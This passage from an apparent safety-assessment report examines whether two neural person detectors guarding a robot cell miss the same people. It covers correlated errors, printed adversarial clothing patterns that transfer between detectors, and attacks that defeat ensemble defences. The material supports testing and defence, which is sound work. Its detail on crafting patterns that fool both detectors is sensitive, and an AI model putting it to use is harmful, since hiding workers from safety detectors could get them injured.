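With a moderate weight, the correlation fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent. With a very large weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 per cent.

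They repeated the experiment with five networks and counted how often at least one was right, which corresponds to a robot that stops when any detector reports a person.

| Training | Mean correlation | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.67 | 96% |
| Together, moderate penalty | 0.53 | 97% |
| Together, strong penalty | 0.43 | 93% |
| Independent errors (calculated) | 0 | Almost 100% |

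With the strong penalty, one of the five networks fell to 39 per cent accuracy. A network this inaccurate makes different mistakes from the others mainly because it makes so many. Another penalty, applied directly to the correlation, made it negative but improved the group less than the moderate penalty did.

Giving the networks different views reduced the correlation much further. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits, rotated them by different angles and gave each of five networks a different flat projection. The mean correlation was about 0.25, and the penalty for shared errors brought no further benefit. The individual networks were right 70 to 82 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five was right 97 per cent of the time.

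If a correlation of 0.25 held for detectors that rarely miss anyone, the second detector would reduce misses by a factor of about four. But the rotations differed by steps of 20 degrees, while the robot cell's cameras stand side by side and have nearly the same view.

Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether the results apply to object detection or to sensors as different as cameras and radar. Their basic networks had only two filtering layers, and misreading a letter is a different kind of error from failing to detect a person. The experiments are good evidence that engineers cannot assume two networks make errors independently, but they do not justify using a correlation of 0.6 or 0.25 in a calculation for a robot cell.

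### Evidence from object detectors

Paired counts for person detectors, with misses separated from false alarms, are hard to find. Nagao and Machida (2026) report the closest recent measurements in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and examined all 21 pairs. For each image, they calculated the share of objects that both detectors got wrong, then averaged the shares across images. The table shows how much different partners helped YOLOv8n, a small detector related to the one that missed so many people in the COCO photographs.

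| Added to YOLOv8n | Objects that all versions got wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% |
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| Same detector, camera 30 cm to the side | 15.5% |
| SSD | 15.3% |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| FCOS | 7.8% |

Pairing YOLOv8n with another YOLO detector removed only about a fifth to a quarter of its errors, while pairing it with FCOS, which has a different architecture, removed more than half. This is more encouraging than the result for small classifiers, where architecture hardly mattered. But SSD, which also has a different architecture, helped YOLOv8n about as little as the other YOLO detectors did. SSD and FCOS formed the best of all 21 pairs, with 7.1 per cent shared errors. A manufacturer could not have picked that pair from the detectors' individual scores, because SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors whose scores Nagao and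 Machida report.

A second camera 30 centimetres away helped much less than the better second detectors. This comparison is somewhat biased against the second camera, because Nagao and Machida scored every view against the objects visible from the centre position. It still suggests that two side-by-side cameras would not help much in the robot cell.

These percentages cover every class of object and count false alarms as well as misses, so none of them is a conditional miss rate for people. A second detector's false alarms also enlarge the denominator, which can make a pair look better than it is. The scenes are simulated streets, and each image is counted separately.

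Other detector studies indicate which people a pair is likely to miss, though not how many. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found the effect of leg position in every detector it tested. *Detect2Rank* (2014), an older study of general object detectors, reports that all of them mostly missed small objects, as did a combination of three. In *Safe Perception* (2022), a rule-based monitor caught most of the objects that a neural lidar detector had missed, and the few it also missed were all heavily occluded. The paper considers these misses harmless because the objects were not directly in the vehicle's way, but a person hidden behind a pallet can be within the robot's reach.

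Some experiments with redundant detectors do not measure shared misses. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues combined two or three YOLOv5 models in a simulated car and deliberately corrupted the weights of some of them. Their results concern how well the remaining models cope with a damaged one, not how often undamaged models miss the same person in a difficult scene.

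### Shared training data and foundation models

Two suppliers working separately can still train on the same pictures, because companies may build their own networks from public collections such as ImageNet and COCO, as Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) point out in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. In their experiments with small photographs, two similar convolutional networks trained on the same images made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model. They trained on 2,000 images and did not try to make the models accurate, so the weak correlations may not hold for more accurate models.

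Developers also often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a general collection, and adjust it with their own images. Detectors A and B could then inherit the same blind spots even if their factory images were separate. Li and colleagues found that when they changed the foundation model, average error rates on different image tasks tended to rise and fall together. They did not test whether two networks built on one foundation model fail on the same picture, which is what the robot cell's manufacturer needs to know. The manufacturer should at least ask both suppliers which public datasets and starting weights they used.

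Suppliers that use the same public dataset inherit the same gaps in its labels. A test set labelled under the same rules would have those gaps too, so failing to detect an unlabelled person would not count as a miss.

### More accurate models and more similar errors

Shared errors may become a larger part of the problem as models improve, though the evidence for this comes from language models, not vision. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had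 different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement that highly accurate models would show by chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Kim and colleagues take questions that both models got wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match. Two detectors that both miss a person have always made the same error, so the figures from Kim and colleagues do not convert into conditional miss rates. The measure that Goel and colleagues use fits detectors better, because for tasks with only two possible answers it reduces to error consistency, which other researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency is the share of cases in which two models are both right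 or both wrong, rescaled so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. For the 4,000 difficult approaches in the invented test, it is 0.38.

It is unknown whether person detectors follow the same trend, but they could, because improving both detectors only on easy approaches raised the conditional miss rate in the easy-and-hard example. The paired test after such an upgrade will also need more approaches than the previous test, because better detectors produce fewer misses to count.

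## Testing whether one crafted pattern hides a person from both detectors

Nobody wore a crafted pattern in the paired tests described so far, so those tests don't show whether one printed jacket could hide its wearer from both detectors. Detector B protects someone wearing a pattern made against A only if that pattern doesn't also fool B and nobody can find another pattern that fools both.

### Why a pattern made for one network can fool another

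*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) first reported the effect in image classifiers. Changes to a picture's pixels that were too small for people to see made a network give the wrong label. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on separate images, which suggests that the errors were not accidents of one network's weights.

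Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, explain geometrically why one input can fool two models. A picture with a million pixel values is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and a change to the picture is a step in some direction. They estimated that the directions in which a small step fools a model span about 25 dimensions, and that two separately trained models share a significant part of them. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the two sets are to overlap. Overlap is common but not inevitable, since they also constructed cases in which inputs that fool one model don't fool the other.

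*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) explains why the directions would overlap. Some details of a picture help predict the right label but are so fragile that a tiny change reverses them. Networks trained on similar pictures learn the same fragile details because they are useful. To test this, the researchers altered pictures until a network gave them a wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, then trained a new network on those pictures with the wrong labels. The new network recognised many ordinary cats, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats.

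Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* with altered pictures that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on these pictures learned nothing useful. Fragile shared details can therefore explain the patterns that fool several networks, but not every pattern that fools one.

More recent experiments support the view that similar training produces shared weaknesses. *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study in which attacks transferred better between object detectors that shared more training data. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated images of faces. They combined six architectures with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images,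 to vary one factor at a time. The table shows how much sharing each factor raised the success rate of a transferred attack.

| Shared by the two networks | First attack (percentage points) | Second attack (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Training images | 3 | 19 |
| Broad type of architecture | 4 | 7 |

The second attack is more like a printed pattern because its alterations survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Under that attack, shared pretraining and shared training images mattered more than shared architecture. If the same holds for person detectors, a manufacturer who trains two different architectures on the same public images has not removed the larger weakness. However, Mamede and colleagues tested small changes to whole images of faces. They also did not examine the networks' internal features, so their explanation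 of why attacks transfer between networks remains an interpretation.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model of separate development, a pattern that transfers between detectors has a high θ, the chance that a randomly trained detector misses the person.

### Lower average precision and unseen people

Most studies of patterns against person detectors report average precision (AP), often called mean average precision. To calculate it, researchers gradually lower the score a detector's boxes need in order to count. At each step they record recall, the share of people found, and precision, the share of boxes that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and 100 per cent is perfect. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

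AP can fall sharply while the detector still reports everyone, because a pattern may break one good box into several partial ones or shrink it until it covers only the head and chest. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show street pictures in which AP drops almost to zero although no person goes completely undetected. They propose a stricter measure, the share of pictures in which at least one person has no box touching them.

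The two measures can rank patterns differently. In their tests on the detector YOLOv3, a pattern made with an older method on another detector, YOLOv4, reduced AP to 28 per cent and made at least one person vanish in 36 per cent of pictures. A pattern made with the new method on a third detector, SSD, reduced AP to 30 per cent but made at least one person vanish in 70 per cent of pictures. An assessor who compared only AP would have judged the second pattern slightly less dangerous.

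AP can also fail to reveal misses, because it depends on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. If a pattern lowered everyone's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and no false alarm scored above 0.3, AP would not change, but a robot cell with a threshold of 0.5 would miss everybody.

The stricter measure also has limits for a robot cell. It counts every picture in which at least one person is hidden, so crowded pictures raise it, and it accepts any box that overlaps a person as a detection. If the box covers only the head and chest, a controller that estimates where people stand from the bottom edge of the box could place someone too far from the robot. The test should therefore measure whether the installed system orders a stop in time.

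### Transfer between person detectors on screen

Wu, Lim and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). They optimised patterns on 10,000 photographs of people from the COCO collection, pasted the patterns onto people in other photographs, and measured AP for several detectors. The table shows some of their results. Unlike the YOLO detectors, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

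| Pattern on the person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2, retrained | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 63% | 82% | 82% |
| Plain grey | 48% | 47% | 66% | 50% |
| Random | 52% | 53% | 70% | 60% |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 11% | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 20% | 16% | 18% | 32% |
| Made on Faster R-CNN | 23% | 13% | 40% | 24% |
| Made on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together | 18% | 11% | 39% | 23% |

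The retrained YOLOv2 has the same architecture as the original but new weights, and the pattern made on the original reduced the retrained model's AP even further. A manufacturer who trains one architecture twice should therefore expect little protection from the second copy. Using a different architecture did not offer much protection either, since the pattern made on YOLOv2 degraded Faster R-CNN slightly more than the pattern made on Faster R-CNN itself.

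The plain grey rectangle lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 32 percentage points just by covering part of the body. That is more than half of the 61 points lost to the YOLOv2 pattern. Without this control, Wu and colleagues would have credited the whole 61-point loss to the optimised pattern.

Bayer and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, later made ten patterns using each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. All the detectors belonged to the YOLO family except the RT-DETR models, which use a transformer architecture. Patterns made using larger networks generally transferred better than those made using smaller ones. Patterns made using RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 networks transferred poorly.

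An assessor should not rely on patterns optimised on the detector being tested. Patterns from almost every other group harmed YOLO-NAS more than those optimised on YOLO-NAS itself, so someone who used only the latter would have overestimated its robustness. All 28 detectors used weights trained on COCO, so the results do not show how much separate training images would help. The researchers also tested the patterns only on screen, and they reported the relative loss of AP rather than how many people the detectors missed.

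*DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes transfer as strong within the YOLO family and within the R-CNN family, but weaker between the two families. Its pattern stays effective when part of it is hidden. The next table shows each detector's AP with the pattern present, counting the detections on unaltered pictures as 100 per cent.

| Made on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
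|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20% | 32% | 60% | 55% | 54% | 66% |
| YOLOv5 | 39% | 56% | 40% | 54% | 51% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 35% | 26% | 39% | 23% | 26% | 29% |

The results only partly support the family rule. The YOLOv2 pattern degraded Faster R-CNN more than it degraded YOLOv5, which is in the same family as YOLOv2. The Faster R-CNN pattern was about as effective on YOLOv5 as the pattern made on YOLOv5, and more effective on YOLOv3 than either YOLO pattern. An assessor could not conclude from these results that a YOLO detector and an R-CNN detector make a safe pair. Patterns also transferred better from Faster R-CNN to the YOLO detectors than in the other direction.

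The strongest transfer figures come from Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), who describe a method called TriPatch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They made patterns on eight detectors and tested each pattern on all eight, using two collections of photographs. No pattern left any detector with an AP above 45 per cent. When patterns made on YOLOv8 were tested on Faster R-CNN, and the reverse, the AP on the INRIA collection of pedestrian pictures was 35 per cent in one direction and 21 per cent in the other.

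The table's labels conflict with the text on which detector was the source and which the target. The text is more plausible, because if the labels were right, a pattern made on YOLOv2 would reduce Faster R-CNN to 1 per cent, while a pattern made on Faster R-CNN itself would reduce it only to 28 per cent. The ceiling of 45 per cent is the same either way. But Yan and colleagues did not test a grey or random pattern for comparison, so some of the loss may come from covering the body rather than from the pattern itself.

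### From separate miss rates to a joint rate

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report miss rates as well as AP in *AdvSerial*, so their results are closer to what a robot cell needs. They rendered clothed figures in street scenes filmed from above. All the optimised patterns below were made on YOLOv2. A detection counted even if the box overlapped the person only slightly (at least a tenth of their combined area).

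The published rates are for each detector separately, but they limit how often both can have missed the same person. If A misses a fraction mA of people who wear the pattern and B misses a fraction mB, the joint rate mAB must satisfy

max(0, mA + mB − 1) ≤ mAB ≤ min(mA, mB)

The last column applies this formula, assuming that both rates refer to the same pictures.

| Clothing pattern | YOLOv2 misses | Faster R-CNN misses | Both miss |
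|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 5% | 0–5% |
| Grey | 13% | 5% | 0–5% |
| Random | 14% | 5% | 0–5% |
| AdvTexture | 40% | 16% | 0–16% |
| AdvPatch | 52% | 21% | 0–21% |
| NatPatch | 69% | 23% | 0–23% |
| AdvSerial | 90% | 77% | 66–77% |

For most patterns, the detectors' separate miss rates barely narrow down how often both miss the same person. NatPatch could have hidden anywhere from nobody to nearly a quarter of the people from both detectors. Finding the joint rate requires testing both detectors on the same people and counting how many both miss, as it does for ordinary difficult scenes.

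Going by the AdvSerial row, both detectors would miss at least two thirds of the wearers. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives a success rate of only 4 to 30 per cent for patterns made on YOLO detectors and tested on Faster R-CNN, and it does not explain the difference. If the rate for Faster R-CNN were 30 per cent and the rate for YOLOv2 still 90, both detectors would miss between 20 and 30 per cent of wearers. That is less than half the first estimate, but still several times the rate for plain clothing.

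Newer detectors resisted the patterns better on average, though unevenly. The AdvSerial pattern made on YOLOv2 caused YOLOv8n to miss 36 per cent of people, YOLOv10n 33 per cent and YOLOv12n 8 per cent. The seven older patterns in the comparison seldom caused any of the three to miss more than 8 per cent, except for AdvReal, which caused YOLOv8n to miss 17 per cent and YOLOv10n 14 per cent. A newer second detector may therefore resist patterns made on an old one, but these tests did not include patterns optimised against both old and newer detectors.

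Huang and colleagues also measured how long a person stayed hidden. In a simulated street crossing, YOLOv2 typically failed to detect the person in about 11 pictures in a row, and at worst in about 29. The cameras in the running example take ten pictures during an approach, so a run of 11 would cover all of them if the pictures came at a similar rate. The method is designed to favour long runs of misses, so misses in successive pictures are far from independent.

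### Printed patterns

A pattern that works on screen often works less well in print. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, tested five objects: a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. Without a pattern, two detectors gave the objects an average score of 0.97. A digital pattern lowered it to 0.66, but the same pattern printed as a sticker lowered it only to 0.90. Printing changed the colours, and camera noise changed most pixels between pictures of the same scene.

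The researchers then optimised patterns under real conditions, using a projector and a camera. A projected pattern reduced the stop sign's score to zero, whereas a printed pattern had left it at 1.00. If a digital pattern works poorly when printed, that is therefore weak evidence that no physical pattern would work. The comparison is limited for workwear because the objects did not move and a projector needs a clear path to a suitable surface.

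In one of these experiments, which resembles the robot cell's two-camera setup, Biton and colleagues ran the same detector on the pictures from both lenses of a stereo camera and kept the higher score, as a one-out-of-two system would. With one of the attacks, the car's score rose from 0.16 for a single lens to 0.59 for the pair, and the cup's from 0.15 to 0.53. With the other attack, the cup's score rose from 0 to 0.64, but the car's stayed at 0. A pattern that fools the detector from one position can fail from a slightly different one, but the manufacturer cannot count on this.

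Wu and colleagues photographed people holding posters and wearing printed tops. Sweatshirts with patterns made on YOLOv2 completely hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half the photographs but did not work well against other detectors. The posters also reduced the performance of FCOS, a detector not used to make them, but the shirts had little effect on it. This is the most reassuring evidence here for using two different detectors, but it dates from 2019 and later attack methods are stronger.

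Later tests with people mostly report results against the detector used to make the pattern. They still show which conditions a test has to cover:

- **Distance.** In the poster tests by Cheng and colleagues, one older pattern fooled YOLOv2 in 12 per cent of pictures at 1.5 metres, 59 per cent at 3 metres and none at 4.5 metres. Yan and colleagues tested their printed pattern only up to 1.5 metres.
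- **Posture.** With a garment made by Huang and colleagues, the detector found people in 36 per cent of pictures when they walked and 9 per cent when they stood. It found the same people in every picture when they wore ordinary clothes.
- **Camera angle.** In simulation, the AdvSerial pattern hid nearly everyone at angles up to 60 degrees but only about 57 per cent in the steepest views from above. Two other patterns did better there, so the most dangerous pattern can depend on where the camera hangs.
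- **Light.** In simulated street scenes, the miss rate with one pattern was 42 per cent on a sunny day and 79 per cent on a clear night. Without the pattern, it was 6 and 31 per cent.

The first two sets of results with printed patterns, from Cheng and Huang, also count a badly placed box as a miss, so they may overstate how often the detectors missed people completely. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) includes trials with cardboard figures at 2 to 9 metres, which covers most camera positions around a robot. In its on-screen tests, patterns made on YOLOv2 transferred well to two YOLOv5 detectors and moderately well to DETR, a transformer detector.

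### What the assessor should measure

The test should measure the share of approaches in which both installed detectors fail to report a person wearing a given pattern in time to stop the robot. Each person should make the same approach several times in different clothing while both cameras record, with the robot's drives locked off. As in the tests without patterns, a light curtain or a script has to establish who was there.

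Suppose the assessor records 200 approaches for each kind of clothing. The counts below are invented.

| Clothing | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workwear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain grey panel | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Random pattern | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pattern optimised against A | 184 | 18 | 17 |
| Pattern optimised against B | 22 | 178 | 20 |
| Pattern optimised against both | 142 | 130 | 108 |

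The plain and random panels show how many misses come from covering the body. If both detectors often missed people with a grey panel, the result would still matter for safety, but it would belong with the natural hard inputs, because a worker carrying a large cardboard box could cause the same problem. Bayer and colleagues found that every network they tested was sensitive to a medium grey, possibly because developers often fill empty parts of training pictures with that colour, so testing several plain colours is safer than testing one. Wu and colleagues also turned an optimised pattern upside down, which keeps its colours and shapes. The upside-down pattern performed poorly, which suggests that the original's effect depended on something more specific than bold printing.

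*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) makes this comparison by reporting the loss of AP relative to reference patterns instead of unpatterned clothing. The average loss was about 37 per cent across several YOLO detectors. The assessor can make the same correction for shared misses in the robot cell. The pattern optimised against both detectors hid its wearer from both in 54 per cent of approaches, and the control panels did so in 1 per cent, so the optimised pattern itself accounts for about 53 percentage points.

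Specialists should search for patterns on one set of recordings and run the final test on another, because if they try 100 patterns and keep the one with the most shared misses, part of its score will be luck. They also need the weights of both networks to optimise patterns against them directly. If a supplier refuses to provide the weights, the assessor can use patterns made on similar networks, but a good result is weaker evidence.

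It makes sense to test patterns on screen first, since running them against thousands of recorded approaches takes little effort. The assessor can then print the most successful patterns and test them in the cell at the distances, angles and light levels that occur there. Patterns that failed narrowly on screen are worth printing too, because printing can change how the patterns rank. When the manufacturer retrains either detector, the specialists have to repeat the search, because the old patterns may fail and new ones may succeed.

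### Low transfer and patterns that defeat both

In the invented test, the pattern optimised against A made B miss only 9 per cent of approaches, and the pattern optimised against B made A miss 11 per cent. With the pattern optimised against A, B also missed 17 of the 184 people A missed, so adding B seemed to reduce misses by a factor of 11. With a pattern optimised against both, B missed 108 of the 142 people A missed, which reduced the factor to 1.3. An assessor who tested only the first two patterns might conclude that the detectors had different weaknesses.

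The geometric account explains how patterns crafted against A can fail against B even when another pattern would fool both. An attack on A uses the direction in which A is weakest, whether or not B shares that weakness. A direction that the two detectors share may be less effective against A but still effective enough to defeat both. A transfer test covers only a few patterns made for another purpose, so it cannot show that no pattern defeats the pair.

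Published results show how much the choice of pattern matters. Cheng and colleagues took two patterns made on YOLOv2 and tested them on YOLOv3. YOLOv3's AP was 88 per cent with AdvTexture, an earlier design, and 32 per cent with DePatch. A test with AdvTexture alone would have made YOLOv3 seem a good partner for YOLOv2.

Mamede and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale. A transferred attack succeeded against another deepfake detector 7 per cent of the time on average with one method and 20 per cent with the other. But at least one attack in their collection succeeded for 64 per cent of pictures, even after they excluded networks that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. This figure is an upper limit for their collection, because it assumes the attacker can pick the best alteration for each picture. A single pattern on a worker's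 jacket has to work throughout an approach, so the corresponding gap for clothing may be smaller.

Optimising a pattern against both detectors at once tests the claim more directly, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst pattern. The joint pattern by Wu and colleagues left an AP of 18 per cent on YOLOv2 and 23 per cent on Faster R-CNN. Their pattern made on YOLOv2 alone did more harm to both, leaving 11 and 22 per cent, so the joint search had evidently missed a better solution. In driving scenes, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns optimised on two detectors also substantially degraded detectors outside the search. An assessor should therefore try patterns made on each detector alone, on both together and on other detectors, and judge the pair by the most harmful one.

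A failed search supports only a limited claim. If nobody goes unseen in 300 independent approaches with one pattern, the shared miss rate for that pattern is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Testing 50 patterns gives 50 such limits but no confidence level for the next pattern, because the 50 are not a random sample of what an attacker might print. The report can state the specialists' methods, effort and findings, but a stronger method published later may overturn the result.

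### Why a transfer rate is not a β

A transfer rate differs from a beta factor, although both are fractions that link a failure of one channel to a failure of the other. Engineers multiply β by a hardware failure rate, but a transfer rate has no such rate to multiply because it applies only when someone is already wearing the pattern.

The rate of shared misses caused by a pattern is

shared misses per approach = f·mAB

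where f is the fraction of approaches in which someone wears it and mAB is the share of those approaches that both detectors miss. Detector A's ordinary miss rate does not appear in the formula.

With the joint pattern in the invented test, mAB is 0.54. If a worker wore it in one approach in 10,000, both detectors would miss that worker about once in every 18,500 approaches, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour at ten approaches an hour. That rate is too high even for the PL a band. The pattern could appear in at most about one approach in 5.4 million if shared misses are to stay below the PL d limit of one in ten million approaches. Whether the safety assessment should cover such deliberate acts is a separate decision.

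A single β also treats the two channels as identical and uses one value for both directions, but transfer can depend heavily on direction. Huang and colleagues found that patterns made on D-DETR, a transformer detector, fooled YOLO detectors about 74 per cent of the time, while patterns made on YOLO detectors fooled D-DETR between 16 and 62 per cent of the time. Using either figure as β would make the result depend on which detector the attacker started with.

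## Making the two channels fail on different inputs

To reduce shared misses, the manufacturer wants the two channels to depend on different things. They might use different training images, which is a small difference, or sensors that work in different ways, which is a more basic one. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest and shows what the channels still share under each.

| What differs | What the channels still share |
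|---|---|
| Training images or architecture | Scene, type of sensor, mounting position, and often the labelling rules that act as the networks' specification |
| Training that aims for different weaknesses | All of the above, and usually the training images |
| Type of sensor, such as camera and lidar | Scene, often the mounting position, labels, calibration, and any software that merges the data |
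| Principle of detection, such as a neural detector and a laser scanner | Objects that block both views, and the plan of the protected area |

### Separate training images and architectures

*NV-DNN* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) varied the training method, the network and the data for classifiers of digits and small photographs. Independent training data reduced shared errors the most, which agrees with the results of Gottschalk and colleagues. For a robot cell, however, splitting one collection of recordings in half gives little independence, because both halves show the same workers and pallets and carry any gaps in the labels. Having a second team record a different factory and write its own labelling rules would remove more of the overlap, at roughly twice the cost.

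The manufacturer also has to ask who or what drew the boxes in the training images, because developers can save work by having one large network label the images for both detectors. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a shared teacher on 20 digit classifiers with varied architectures and training. They trained all 20 further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network, then counted how many different attacks it took to fool 85 per cent of the group. The number fell substantially, but each classifier on its own remained about as easy to attack as before, so testing them separately would not have revealed the change.

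The same researchers found that groups of networks that differed in architecture as well as training took many more attacks to defeat than groups that differed only in their starting weights. But the most varied group was also the most accurate, at 99.2 per cent against 98.0, so variety may not explain the whole gain. A result for a large group also does not show whether a single pattern can defeat a particular pair.

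Pairing a convolutional network with a transformer can help, partly because the two tend to rely on different areas of an image, according to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025). As a result, attacks have carried over less well between the two types. The paper uses this difference to build a better attack, which combines information from the areas each type relies on and the areas it neglects. On photographs, the new attack outperformed two leading methods by 15.0 and 9.6 per cent on average. A pair of detectors that resisted the attacks of 2024 may therefore be fooled by newer ones.

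*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes similar attacks outside vision. Using a different architecture for the target made transferred attacks notably less successful but did not stop them. An attacker who trained several substitute models with varied architectures regained some of the lost success, so a different architecture makes an attack more work.

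### Networks trained to have different weaknesses

Developers can reward two networks for differing during training rather than leave the difference to chance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, a training method for ensembles, or groups of networks that answer together. ADP encourages the networks to agree on the right answer but to spread their remaining probability over different wrong ones. For a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "deer".

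This idea does not carry over directly to the robot cell. A detector that decides only between "person" and "no person" has a single wrong answer, so ADP would have nothing to vary.

ADP also failed when its original test was repeated with a stronger attack. The accuracy first reported for an ensemble under attack was 48 per cent on small photographs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used the same trained networks and the same limit on pixel changes, and improved the attack step by step.

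| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once a standard attack had enough steps to finish its search. Two other ensemble defences did little better. One fell from a reported 57 per cent to below 5 per cent, and the other, which combined networks of different numerical precision, fell to 1.5 per cent. An assessor given a low transfer rate by a supplier should therefore ask how long the attack ran and whether anyone adapted it to the pair of detectors.

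Later methods addressed transfer more directly. *DVERGE* (2020) trains networks to rely on different fragile details of a picture. Only 3 to 6 per cent of the attacks that fooled one of its networks also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for ADP. *TRS* (2021) encourages networks to be sensitive to different small changes and makes each network respond more smoothly to change.

Low transfer between the networks did not make them robust. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined groups of three networks trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS and found that none of the individual networks resisted direct attack. An attack designed for the whole group did much better than a standard one against the DVERGE and TRS groups, so this is a second case in which testing with a standard attack overstated the protection. The result does not prove that a DVERGE pair would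 fail in the cell, because those groups picked one network at random for each picture and the attack did not have to fool all three at once. In the cell, an attack would have to fool both detectors at once, since either can stop the robot.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the attack. In one test in *TRS*, raising the permitted change to each pixel from 1 to 2 per cent of the brightness range reduced accuracy from 51 to 16 per cent for TRS and from 39 to 13 per cent for DVERGE. A printed jacket can replace every colour in the area it covers, which is a much larger change than that test allowed.

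*Learning from Peers* (2025) argues that ADP and TRS adjust all networks together, so improving one can harm another, and that DVERGE neglects attacks on the group as a whole. Its method updates each network separately but takes account of the group's errors. Among the methods compared, it reports the lowest success rate for attacks built against one network and tried on another. The tests used small photographs and did not include person detectors.

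### Hardening both detectors in the same way

A manufacturer might prefer to make each detector robust separately. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared adversarially trained and standard image classifiers. They made attacks on four smaller networks of each kind and tried them on eight larger ones of each kind, using 2,000 photographs. The table shows the larger networks' accuracy under these attacks.

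| Attack made on | Standard target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 33% | 48% |
| Hardened network | 27% | 13% |

Hardened networks resisted attacks developed on standard networks, but they did worst against attacks developed on other hardened networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them a shared weakness. If they are right, hardening detectors A and B with the same method could improve each one's score but make the pair easier to defeat with a single pattern.

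Hardening only one detector does not clearly prevent the same input from fooling both. Standard networks were 27 per cent accurate against attacks made on a hardened network, slightly less accurate than against attacks made on another standard network. However, a hardened detector is itself harder to fool, and these figures do not measure how often one picture fooled both the network it was made to attack and the target.

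*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports the same conflict with a different kind of hardening, which limits how much a small change in the input can alter a network's output. This limit made each network more robust but the group less diverse, so more attacks transferred between networks. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, trains matching layers of the networks to respond to different directions of change. It reduced transfer, including between different architectures. A manufacturer could reasonably try this method, but would still need to search for patterns that fool both installed detectors, because these experiments used classifiers rather than detectors.

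### Different sensors

Adding a second type of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. Lidar uses laser light, radar uses radio waves and a thermal camera detects heat. A pattern that fools a camera-based detector through its printed colours has little effect on the shape a lidar measures or on the wearer's body heat, and dim light does not hide people from any of the three sensors.

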